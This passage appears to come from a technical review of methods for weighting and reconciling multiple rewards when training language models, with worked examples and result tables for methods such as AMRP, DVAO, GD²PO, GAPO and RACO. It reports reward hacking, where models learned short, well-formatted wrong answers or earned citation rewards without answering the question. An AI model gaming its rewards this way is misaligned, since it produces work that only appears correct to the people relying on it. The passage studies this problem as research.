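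ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. A model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3, and the single-score model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scored 83.6. ArmoRM's gain over the single-score model came mainly from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat prompts (65.1 to 76.8). But the comparison doesn't show how much the gating network contributed, because ArmoRM also had different training data and the verbosity correction.

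Prompt-dependent weights are also limited in reinforcement learning because all the responses in a rollout group answer the same prompt and so share the same weights. Within the group, the reward is a weighted sum with fixed weights. If the network gives brevity any weight on a mathematics prompt, B gains over A, but C gains over D by the same amount.

### Giving unreliable safety rules less weight

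Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, compared a gating network of this kind with a much simpler method. They had a large language model rate the responses in 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. For each rule, they measured how often the preferred response got the higher rating. They also measured how spread out the ratings were, using entropy, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

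Rules with high entropy were worse at identifying the preferred response. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. ENCORE therefore sets the weight of rule $k$ from its entropy $H_k$:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau=2.$$

Suppose there are only two rules. The first spreads its ratings evenly over five values, and the second gives 90% of responses one rating and the rest another. Their entropies are 1.61 and 0.33, so they get weights of 0.34 and 0.66. The weights are computed from the whole dataset, so they are the same for every prompt, unlike ArmoRM's.

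On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE was right on 88.5% of pairs, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a gating network applied to the same scores. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different backbone, ENCORE scored 83.1%, equal weights 77.7% and random weights 80.6%.

The link between entropy and accuracy was observed in ten rules and need not hold for others. A rule that gave every preferred response a 1 and every rejected one a 0 would be perfectly accurate, yet its entropy would be the highest possible for a pass-or-fail rating. Li and colleagues prove that training would give a "maximally entropic" rule a negligible weight, but their proof assumes that such a rule can't tell good responses from bad ones. They also tested only how well the combined score ranks pairs and did not train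 a language model with it.

### Rewarding progress on the Pareto front

The other approach changes the weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, proposed one method for developers who have already chosen weights and another for those who haven't.

The first method uses hypervolume, a measure of how good a set of trade-offs is. On a graph with accuracy on one axis and brevity on the other, each saved version of the model is a point, and that point and the origin are opposite corners of a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. Two versions that score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6) cover an area of 0.39. A third that scores (0.7, 0.5) adds 0.04, while one that scores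 (0.5, 0.3) adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside the others.

After each training step, the method tests the model on validation problems and computes the area $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ that the new version adds. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV}).$$

The factor is 0.5 after a step that adds no area and 0.56 after one that adds 0.04. The developer's weights don't change, so the method scales the whole reward without altering the balance between its parts.

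Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels this factor. The method should then make no difference unless the rewards also contain a term that the factor doesn't multiply, such as a KL penalty. The GRPO results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 are indeed mixed. With half the weight on accuracy, the method raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850, but with equal weights it lowered accuracy from 0.832 to 0.825.

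Under REINFORCE, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the factor acts much like a change in step size. Accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805 with the accuracy-focused weights and fell from 0.798 to 0.788 with equal weights. The equal-weight runs had the largest factors, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the updates in those runs were too aggressive.

### Setting the weights from gradients

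Their second method does change the balance. It computes the gradient $\nabla J_i$ of each objective separately and then updates the weights:

$$I_i=\Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k\Big\rangle,\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu},$$

after which it rescales the weights to add up to 1. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others.

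Suppose the accuracy gradient has length 2, the brevity gradient has length 1, and their dot product is −1. Then $I$ is 4 − 1 = 3 for accuracy and 1 − 1 = 0 for brevity. With $\eta/\mu=0.1$, equal weights become 0.57 and 0.43 after one step. The objective with the stronger gradient gains weight, whether or not it is more important. Doubling a reward's scale doubles its gradient, so the designer still has to choose the scales carefully.

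The table compares this method with fixed weights on MATH-500. Each cell gives accuracy, response length in tokens, and clarity, averaged over the saved versions on each run's Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Fixed, half on accuracy | Fixed, equal | Weights from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 0.764 / 1,375 / 0.830 | 0.760 / 1,336 / 0.850 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 |
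| RLOO | 0.815 / 1,100 / 0.905 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

The method gave shorter responses at the same or better accuracy and needed about six fewer training steps on average to reach its Pareto front. However, a third set of fixed weights, favouring conciseness and clarity, reached an accuracy of 0.830 under RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group.

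During training, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Yet the responses were shorter than under any of the fixed weights, all of which put more weight on conciseness. A fixed weight of a fifth might have worked as well, but Lu and colleagues didn't try one, so it is unclear whether the gain came from adjusting the weights or from their final values.

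Computing a separate gradient for each reward also slows training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, timed the method on tool calling with two rewards. It lengthened a GRPO step from 69 to 180 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 119 to 344 seconds for one with 3 billion. The gradient-based weights raised overall accuracy in three of four comparisons with equal weights, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the fourth.

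Lu and colleagues report that neither of their methods helps much when a model can't improve on both objectives. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy. They think these models had either reached their limit in pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn some of the objectives, and that post-training alone can't easily fix either problem. They suggest that future methods should prioritize one objective in such cases. COVER, the covariance-based controller described earlier, has the same limit.

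### Raising the rewards that lag

Some rules need much less computation and use only the rewards themselves. *DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a model is only as good as its weakest skill. Its "inverse" version gives more weight to rewards with low average scores. Its "delta" version gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved, on the assumption that they can improve further. A reward that is low and not improving therefore gains weight under the inverse version but loses it under the delta version.

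Neither version was reliably better than equal weights. In question answering with citations, Llama-3-8B averaged 48.7 on one dataset with equal weights, 49.2 with the inverse version and 47.7 with the delta version. The clearest improvement was on a set of eight online-shopping tasks, where the same model averaged 48.3 before training, 45.9 with equal weights and 51.6 with the inverse version. Training a model with 1 billion parameters lowered its average under all three weightings.

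In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different team from PAPO's developers, give an example of the problem that such rules address. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards: for a correct answer, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right tags, and for length. The length reward was 1 up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where the program cut the response off.

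Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had started to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3. A response that hit the token limit usually scored 0 because it never reached its answer or closed its tags. If a real attempt at the problem either earns all three points or runs out of tokens, it has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to score higher on average than a quick wrong answer.

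### One step of AMRP

Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), computes three signals for each reward. It keeps a moving average $\mu_i$ of the reward, a similar estimate $\sigma_i$ of its standard deviation, and the latest change $\Delta_i$ in the moving average. With $\bar\mu$ the mean of the $\mu_i$, and $\mathrm{sp}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth function that is near zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$, the signals are

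$$\underbrace{S_i=\mathrm{sp}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)}_{\text{shortfall}},\qquad \underbrace{V_i=1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}}_{\text{volatility}},\qquad \underbrace{P_i=\mathrm{sp}(-k_p\Delta_i)}_{\text{progress}}.$$

The first is large for a reward that is behind the others, the second for one that varies a lot relative to its average, and the third for one that has stopped improving or is getting worse. AMRP multiplies them and rescales the results so that the $K$ weights average 1:

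$$U_i=S_iV_iP_i,\qquad w_i=K\,\frac{a_iU_i}{\sum_j a_jU_j}.$$

The constants $a_i$ are priors, which the designer can use to favour some rewards. They are all 1 by default.

Take the two rewards of the running example at a point where 20% of responses are correct and 80% are short. Both have a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose that the average for correctness has just fallen by 0.01 and the one for brevity has risen by 0.02. In the mathematics experiments, $k_s$ and $k_p$ were 5 and $\lambda$ was 1, which gives:

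| Reward | Shortfall | Volatility | Progress | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.70 | 3.0 | 0.72 | 3.67 | 1.90 |
| Brevity | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

A now scores 1.90, B 2.00, C 0.10 and D 0, so A and C are no longer tied. But C still scores higher than D, so GRPO still rewards quick guesses when every answer is wrong.

In practice, AMRP mostly gives weight to whichever reward has the lowest score, because two of its three signals add little information. For a pass-or-fail reward, the ratio $\sigma_i/\mu_i$ depends only on the share of responses that pass, so the volatility signal is a second measure of how low the reward is. The progress signal hardly changes, since a change of 0.01 in the average alters it by less than 4% and the moving average moves too slowly to change by more than 0.1 per step.

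### What AMRP gained and what it cost

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.5% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| DRBO, delta | 51.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% |

AMRP was the only method that left the model more accurate than before training. It beat equal weights by 23 points, but mostly because equal weights made the model less accurate, and its gain over the untrained model was under 5 points. It also lost a quarter of the format compliance. AMRP had the lowest overall score of the trained models, which Yuan and colleagues calculate as the plain average of the three columns. It scored 66.8, compared with 75.4 for equal weights and 80.7 for the delta version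 of DRBO. They consider the trade-off worthwhile because hard problems need long reasoning. That is reasonable if the developer wants accuracy, but it is harder to reconcile with their description of AMRP as a method that balances the rewards.

The trade-off was much milder for DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose accuracy rose from 15.9% with equal weights to 18.6% with AMRP while its format score stayed at about 97%. In question answering with citations, both rewards improved. Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score rose from 37.4 with equal weights to 65.7, and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. Under equal weights, models could earn the citation reward by describing a relevant document without answering the question. When the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, AMRP added only about half a point.

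The size of the accuracy gain on mathematics is uncertain, partly because the main results come from single runs. One of the three test sets has only 30 problems. Each was repeated 32 times, but the model always chose its most probable token, so the repeats add little information. Accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the settings Yuan and colleagues tried for AMRP's constants, with the default scoring highest. Removing the progress signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which is surprisingly large for a signal that barely changes the weights. All of these versions still scored far above the 37.5% reached with equal weights, so the advantage over equal weights is probably real even if the differences between versions of AMRP are noise.

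AMRP helps less when the algorithm already standardises each reward, as GDPO does. With GDPO, switching from equal weights to AMRP raised accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2% but lowered the share of correctly formatted responses from 86.2% to 66.4%.

### Following the spread of the rewards

*SAW*, by He and colleagues, uses a simpler rule that weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean over the training batch. When nearly every response earns a reward, this ratio approaches zero and the weight shifts to the other rewards. In tool calling, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward then rose sooner than it did with equal weights. The final accuracy gains over equal weights were small, between 0.1 and 1.0 points in four comparisons, and SAW added less than 3% to the training time.

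Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, also use the spread, but within each rollout group. DVAO standardises each reward and then weights it by $w_k\sigma_k$, the developer's weight times the reward's standard deviation in the group. Multiplying by $\sigma_k$ undoes the division by $\sigma_k$ in the standardisation, so the advantage simplifies to

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{i,k}-\mu_k)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}.$$

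The numerator is the fixed weighted sum of the rewards minus its mean, so DVAO ranks the responses in a group exactly as GRPO does with fixed weights. The two methods differ only in the divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which is small when the rewards oppose each other and cancel. This cancellation does not shrink DVAO's divisor, so DVAO's updates are smaller than GRPO's when the rewards conflict.

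With equal weights, DVAO gives the four responses A to D advantages of 0, 1, 0 and −1, while GRPO gives them 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. For a group with one response like A and one like C, and a weight of 0.5 on brevity, the advantages are +0.33 and −0.33 instead of +1 and −1. Shrinking the advantages is a sensible response to conflict. CorrGRPO does the opposite, and produced advantages of 250 for the same pair. But when every answer is wrong, DVAO rewards guessing as strongly as GRPO does.

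Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on correctness and length. DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter model and 47.5% for the 8-billion one, compared with 39.0% and 46.3% for GRPO on the fixed weighted sum. Over 99% of the DVAO-trained models' responses were within the length limit. The larger model reached 52.6% when trained on correctness alone, so adding the length reward still lowered accuracy. In tool calling, DVAO was about five points more accurate than the weighted sum for both models tested. GDPO collapsed to 13.4% and 14.7% in the mathematics runs, below the untrained models. It did not collapse in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the weighted sum is the safer comparison for DVAO.

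### Whose priorities do automatic weights follow?

A low score does not show that a reward deserves more weight, but AMRP and SAW both set weights by which rewards are lagging rather than by the developer's priorities. Suppose a model's answers are correct 90% of the time but short only 10% of the time, which would suit a developer who cares mainly about correctness. If both averages are steady, AMRP gives brevity a weight of 1.96 and correctness 0.04, so a short wrong answer scores almost 50 times as much as a long correct one. SAW's rule would give brevity 90% of the weight.

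This problem does not appear in AMRP's mathematics results, because the reward that lagged was also the one that mattered. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the 4-billion-parameter model was right about 5% of the time before training and gave a negative answer 0.5% of the time. With these figures and steady averages, AMRP would initially weight the pointless reward for negative numbers almost three times as heavily as the reward for correctness.

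The usual reply is that the designer can build in priorities. AMRP has priors $a_i$, DRBO multiplies its weights by preset targets, and He and colleagues suggest multiplying SAW's weights by constants. The few tests of this are inconclusive. Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the prior of format and length. They got 60.2% accuracy and 69.8% correct format, practically the same as the 60.7% and 70.2% without a prior. That isn't surprising, since AMRP already favoured accuracy. They didn't try a prior that favoured format, which would have been a better test.

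Chen and colleagues set DRBO's targets for fluency, correctness and citations to 1, 2 and 3, giving citations the highest priority. Under the delta version, citations improved from 68.4 to 69.5, but fluency, the lowest priority, improved most, from 24.1 to 33.1. Under the inverse version, correctness fell by more than a point. Changing the targets worked better in the shopping experiments, where doubling the target for one of the eight tasks raised that task's score from 33.2 to 44.6.

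A multiplier changes the ratio between the weights but doesn't guarantee a particular balance. In the example with 90% correct and 10% short responses, the developer would need a prior of about 50 to 1 just to make the two weights equal, and the necessary ratio would change as the model improved. Two other designs give the developer firmer control. *JudgePanel* (2026) adjusts each weight by the gap between the reward's average and a target that the developer chooses. A developer who wants only a tenth of responses to be short can set that as the target, and the weight on brevity stops growing once the model reaches it. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) bases the weights on the remaining room for improvement but sets a minimum weight for every reward.

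Fixed weights don't reliably make a model follow a developer's priorities either. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams, with rewards for valid syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. Over 48 configurations, equal weights consistently did better than weights that emphasised one of the three. The extra emphasis failed to improve the favoured quality and sometimes made the model repeatedly produce the same kind of poor diagram.

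A gate would protect the priority more directly, because it acts on each response rather than on averages. But with 98% of the weight on brevity, A would score 0.04 and B 2.00, so GRPO would give A a negative advantage in the group of four. A developer who combines the two methods would still need to set a minimum weight on correctness.

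## How can a conflict be detected, and what can be done about it?

Adaptive weights change how much a reward counts for a whole batch, whether or not the rewards disagree about a particular response. A conflict detector checks for such disagreement. Training can then drop the affected responses, reduce their influence or change the direction of the update. Detectors differ mainly in where they check for disagreement, which determines the conflicts they can find.

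### In preference data

DPO trains on preference pairs by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, proposed training only on pairs that every reward ranks the same way. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the test is

$$r_j(x,y_w)>r_j(x,y_l)\quad\text{for every reward } j.$$

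In the running example, the pair "A over C" fails because C is shorter. The inequality is strict, so only "B over D" passes. Counting ties as agreement would also admit "C over D", which would teach the model to prefer a quick guess to a long wrong answer.

The argument for the test comes from the gradient. For a single pair, DPO moves the parameters along a positive multiple of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. An objective that ranks the pair the other way swaps the two terms, so it moves the parameters in the opposite direction. On any one pair, two objectives therefore move the parameters in either the same direction or opposite directions.

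Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) published a fuller version of the work as *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*. Their proof concerns variants of DPO that add a second reward $r_2$ to the loss. For one pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$ with

$$z=\frac{\beta}{w_1}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]-\frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)\big],$$

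and the size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$. The second reward changes only this size. At the start of training with equal weights, the factor is 0.73 if the preferred response leads by one point on $r_2$, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0.27 if it trails by one point. On a consistent pair, the second reward therefore strengthens the update instead of weakening it.

The proof does not fully support the paper's claim that consistent pairs ensure improvement on all objectives, because it covers only one pair at a time. The same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, so an update that helps both objectives on one prompt can harm one of them on another prompt.

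Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a model already trained to be harmless. They trained it further on helpfulness data, using either all the pairs, only the conflicting ones, or only the consistent ones. The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful requests, and how often GPT-4o rated the model's answers to ordinary requests as more helpful than those of the model before any preference training.

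| Training pairs | Safe replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the consistent pairs preserved safety but brought only a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may explain this. But the conflicting pairs were also only part of the dataset, and they raised helpfulness more than the full dataset did. They evidently contain much of what the model needs to learn to be helpful.

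In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked whether siblings should be allowed to marry. It gave a full explanation (0.6 for helpfulness, 0.9 for harmlessness), a vaguer one (0.5 and 0.8) and a bare "no" (0.4 and 1.0). The filter keeps only the comparison between the two explanations, because the full one scores higher on both measures. It discards both comparisons with the bare "no", so the training data no longer indicate whether the model should explain its answer or give the safer "no".

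### Replacing the pairs that fail

To recover the lost helpfulness, Xu and colleagues sample eight new responses per prompt, add the original two and score all ten on every reward. Among the consistent pairs, they choose the one with the largest gap in the objective they are training, or in the weighted sum if they are training several. In the running example, this replaces "A over C" with "B over D", which works only if the model sometimes writes a response like B.

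In the same experiment, the model trained on the new pairs gave safe replies 84.4% of the time and had a 71.1% win rate. It was almost as helpful as the model trained on all the original pairs, and far safer. Sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40 minutes for 10,000 prompts on eight GPUs.

Much of the benefit comes from the new responses rather than the consistency test. When Xu and colleagues trained on both objectives at once, the average of the two scores rose from 63.6% with the original data to 86.7%, the paper's headline gain of 23 points. Choosing the new pairs by weighted sum, without the test, gave an average of 82.0%. Adding the test raised safety by 2.3 points and helpfulness by 7.0. In another experiment, which trained for harmlessness and then helpfulness, removing the test lowered the share of safe replies from 84.2% to 70.0% but raised the win rate from 62.9% to 69.6%.

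Mixing some conflicting pairs back in moves the model along the same trade-off between safety and win rate. With 10% of mildly conflicting pairs, safe replies fell from 84.4% to 82.1% and the win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0%. With 20%, safe replies fell to 75.0% and the win rate rose to 74.3%. The share of conflicting pairs works much like a weight that the designer has to choose.

The paper also compares the method with GRPO on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards. With GRPO, 90.2% of replies were safe and the win rate was 74.0%, compared with 96.3% and 77.0% for DPO on the consistent pairs.

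### In rollout groups

Liu and colleagues, a different team from GDPO's developers, apply a similar test during reinforcement learning. Their method, GD²PO, starts from the separately standardised rewards of GDPO. A "hard" filter removes a response from the update if any two of its standardised rewards have opposite signs. Zeros count as neutral. A softer filter measures how much of the signal survives when the rewards are added:

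$$\mathrm{SNR}_i=\frac{\big|\sum_k w_kA_{i,k}\big|}{\sum_k |w_kA_{i,k}|},$$

where $A_{i,k}$ is the standardised reward $k$ of response $i$. The ratio is 1 if all the rewards agree and 0 if they cancel completely. The filter keeps responses above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the main experiments where Liu and colleagues state it.

GD²PO then multiplies the whole update for a prompt by the share of responses it kept. The stated reason is that an average over few responses is less reliable. But the loss still divides by the original group size, so dropping responses already reduces the prompt's influence. If four of eight similar responses remain, the two reductions together leave the prompt with about a quarter of its original influence.

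With equal weights, the filter doesn't change the result for A and C, because GDPO already gives both an advantage of zero. The filter keeps B and D, and the final multiplication halves their advantages from +2 and −2 to +1 and −1. Removing A doesn't enlarge B's advantage unless the program standardises the batch again afterwards, although Liu and colleagues describe the filter as preserving and enhancing the useful advantages.

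The filter matters more when the cancellation is incomplete. In the earlier group of eight, GDPO gave four long right answers an advantage of 0.62 each and one short wrong answer 1.65. The hard filter removes all five, because each does well on one reward and badly on the other. Only the three long wrong answers remain, with advantages of −1.38 each before the multiplication. The model no longer learns to guess from this group, but it doesn't learn from the right answers either.

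With equal weights, the softer filter can't separate the right answers from the guess, because the ratio is 0.45 for both. A brevity weight of 0.25 changes the ratio to 0.83 for the right answers and 0.20 for the guess, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the former and drop the latter. PAPO applies the same sign test but keeps the direction of the primary reward, so it would not discard the right answers.

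Liu and colleagues tested GD²PO on tool calling. They rewarded correct calls and longer reasoning, and in half the experiments they also rewarded correct format. The table shows the percentage of correct calls, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Model and number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | Hard filter | Softer filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 6.4 | 53.0 ± 4.0 | 52.4 ± 3.2 |
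| Qwen2.5-3B, two | 61.2 ± 1.0 | 61.6 ± 2.0 | 62.9 ± 1.6 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 55.4 ± 2.0 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 58.8 ± 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three | 47.8 ± 8.0 | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 54.5 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, three | 60.4 ± 3.1 | 60.5 ± 3.1 | 60.8 ± 2.6 | 61.0 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 56.9 ± 2.0 | 60.7 ± 2.0 | 61.4 ± 1.4 | 62.8 ± 3.0 |

In each row, the better of the two filters beats both baselines, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. These gains are consistent, but they are small compared with the differences between runs, so no single row is convincing on its own. Tool calling is also an easy case, because every method ended with a nearly perfect length reward, so there was little conflict between length and correctness.

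Helpfulness and safety conflicted throughout training, which makes them a better test. The hard filter beat GDPO on both rewards for both models on all three test sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 5.43 with GRPO, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the hard filter. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 5.76, 5.76 and 5.81. But the same reward models scored the responses in training and testing, so the results don't rule out reward hacking.

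### In gradients

Two objectives can also conflict through the model's parameters. Their gradients are usually said to conflict when their dot product is negative. For example, if a model has only two parameters and the gradients are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,1)$, their dot product is −2. A small step along their sum, (−1, 1), improves the second objective but harms the first, because the sum's dot product with $g_1$ is −1.

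PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training one model on several tasks, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other before adding them. Here $g_1$ becomes (0.2, 0.4), which is perpendicular to $g_2$, and $g_2$ becomes (0, 1), which is perpendicular to $g_1$. Their sum, (0.2, 1.4), improves both objectives.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), from 2012, instead looks for the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce:

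$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

If the shortest vector isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, no small step can improve them all, and the model is at a Pareto-stationary point. Every Pareto-optimal model is at such a point, but other models can be too. In the example, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the shortest vector is (0.1, 0.3), whose dot product with either gradient is 0.1.

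In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that MGDA makes equal progress on all objectives that have positive weights. They regard this as a weakness, because an objective that has nearly converged slows progress on the rest. If $g_1$ shrinks to (0.1, 0), the common rate of progress falls from 0.1 to 0.002, although the second objective has as much room to improve as before.

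A method called GAPO, unrelated to the GAPO paper that defined prompt-level accuracy, divides each gradient by its length to the power $p$ and then applies MGDA. Progress on each objective becomes proportional to its gradient's length to the power $p$, so objectives with longer gradients advance faster. With two objectives and $p=1$, the method simply makes the gradients equally long and averages them. No optimisation is needed, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length always gives each a weight of one half.

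In one variant, the user can weight the normalised gradients, but then the update is no longer guaranteed to improve both objectives. In the example, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would harm the first objective.

### Staying close to the chosen weights

Another approach begins with the weighted sum that the developer wants and corrects it only within limits. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from 2021, searches near the average gradient for the direction that most helps the objective gaining least. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt it to language models in a method called RACO. With $g_0=\sum_i w_ig_i$ as the developer's weighted gradient, the direction $d$ solves

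$$\max_d\,\min_i\; g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The solution adds to $g_0$ a correction of length $c\|g_0\|$, which points along another weighted average of the gradients, with weights $p_i$. Chen and colleagues found that the correction often favoured the objective the developer cared about less, so they cap each $p_i$ at the developer's weight $w_i$. For example, if the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the cap changes the correction weights to 0.3 and 0.2, which gives the first objective more weight than the second.

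The table applies each method to the two example gradients. The gains are dot products, so they show the rate of improvement for a very small step.

| Method | Direction | Gain on first | Gain on second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | (0.05, 0.22) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| RACO, equal weights, $c=0.4$ | (−0.22, 0.5) | −0.22 | 0.93 |
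| RACO, equal weights, $c=0.8$ | (0.07, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Chen and colleagues used $c=0.4$ for the Qwen and Llama models tuned to follow instructions. In the example, that correction is too small to prevent harm to the first objective.

The RACO paper proves that its method approaches points where the gradient of the fixed weighted loss is zero, and that these points are Pareto-stationary. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss approaches such points too, so the theorem doesn't show that handling conflicts leads to a better model. The paper's bound on the speed of convergence is best at $c=0$, where there is no correction. A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, limiting the correction weights improves the guaranteed progress per step on the weighted loss, because it turns the correction towards the plain weighted gradient.

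### What the gradient methods achieved

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared GAPO with MGDA, a method that adapts the reward weights, and Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. They scored each method with the reward models used in training.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
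| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Adaptive weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO improved on MGDA in both respects, but MGDA was no better overall than adapting the reward weights. Li and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF did poorly because the starting model already came close to its safety limit, so the method soon reduced the weight on harmlessness. A stricter limit might have given a different result.

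The variant with user-chosen weights allows the closest comparison with a fixed weighted sum. It did better than the weighted sum in most cases where the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse where they were 0.2 and 0.8. A conflict-aware update thus seems more helpful when the developer wants to balance the objectives than when one clearly matters more.

Chen and colleagues trained with DPO-style losses instead of reinforcement learning. In one task, they used 92,858 pairs of summaries to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, with one objective for quality and one for brevity. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was longer. Weighted losses generally improved the favoured objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

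They measured each objective by how strongly the model prefers the winning summary to the losing one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a conflicting pair, the two measures add up to 1, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. A joint improvement must therefore come from the pairs where quality and brevity agree, which Xu and colleagues' filter would keep.

GPT-5.1, giving priority to harmlessness, compared RACO's responses to safety prompts with those of models trained on a fixed weighted loss. Across four models and three weight settings, RACO won between 48% and 70% of the comparisons, averaging 57%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, so a result like 53% is barely distinguishable from a tie.

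These methods need a separate gradient for each objective, and one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Li and colleagues make GAPO practical by using only the last layer's gradients to choose the weights, which avoids storing several full gradients. However, their guarantee then covers only that layer, and the objectives may still conflict in the others. Computing separate gradients also more than doubled the length of a training step in the tool-calling runs described earlier.

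A test for negative dot products between gradients can miss the problem, since Lu and Jiang saw accuracy fall even though the gradients did not conflict strongly.

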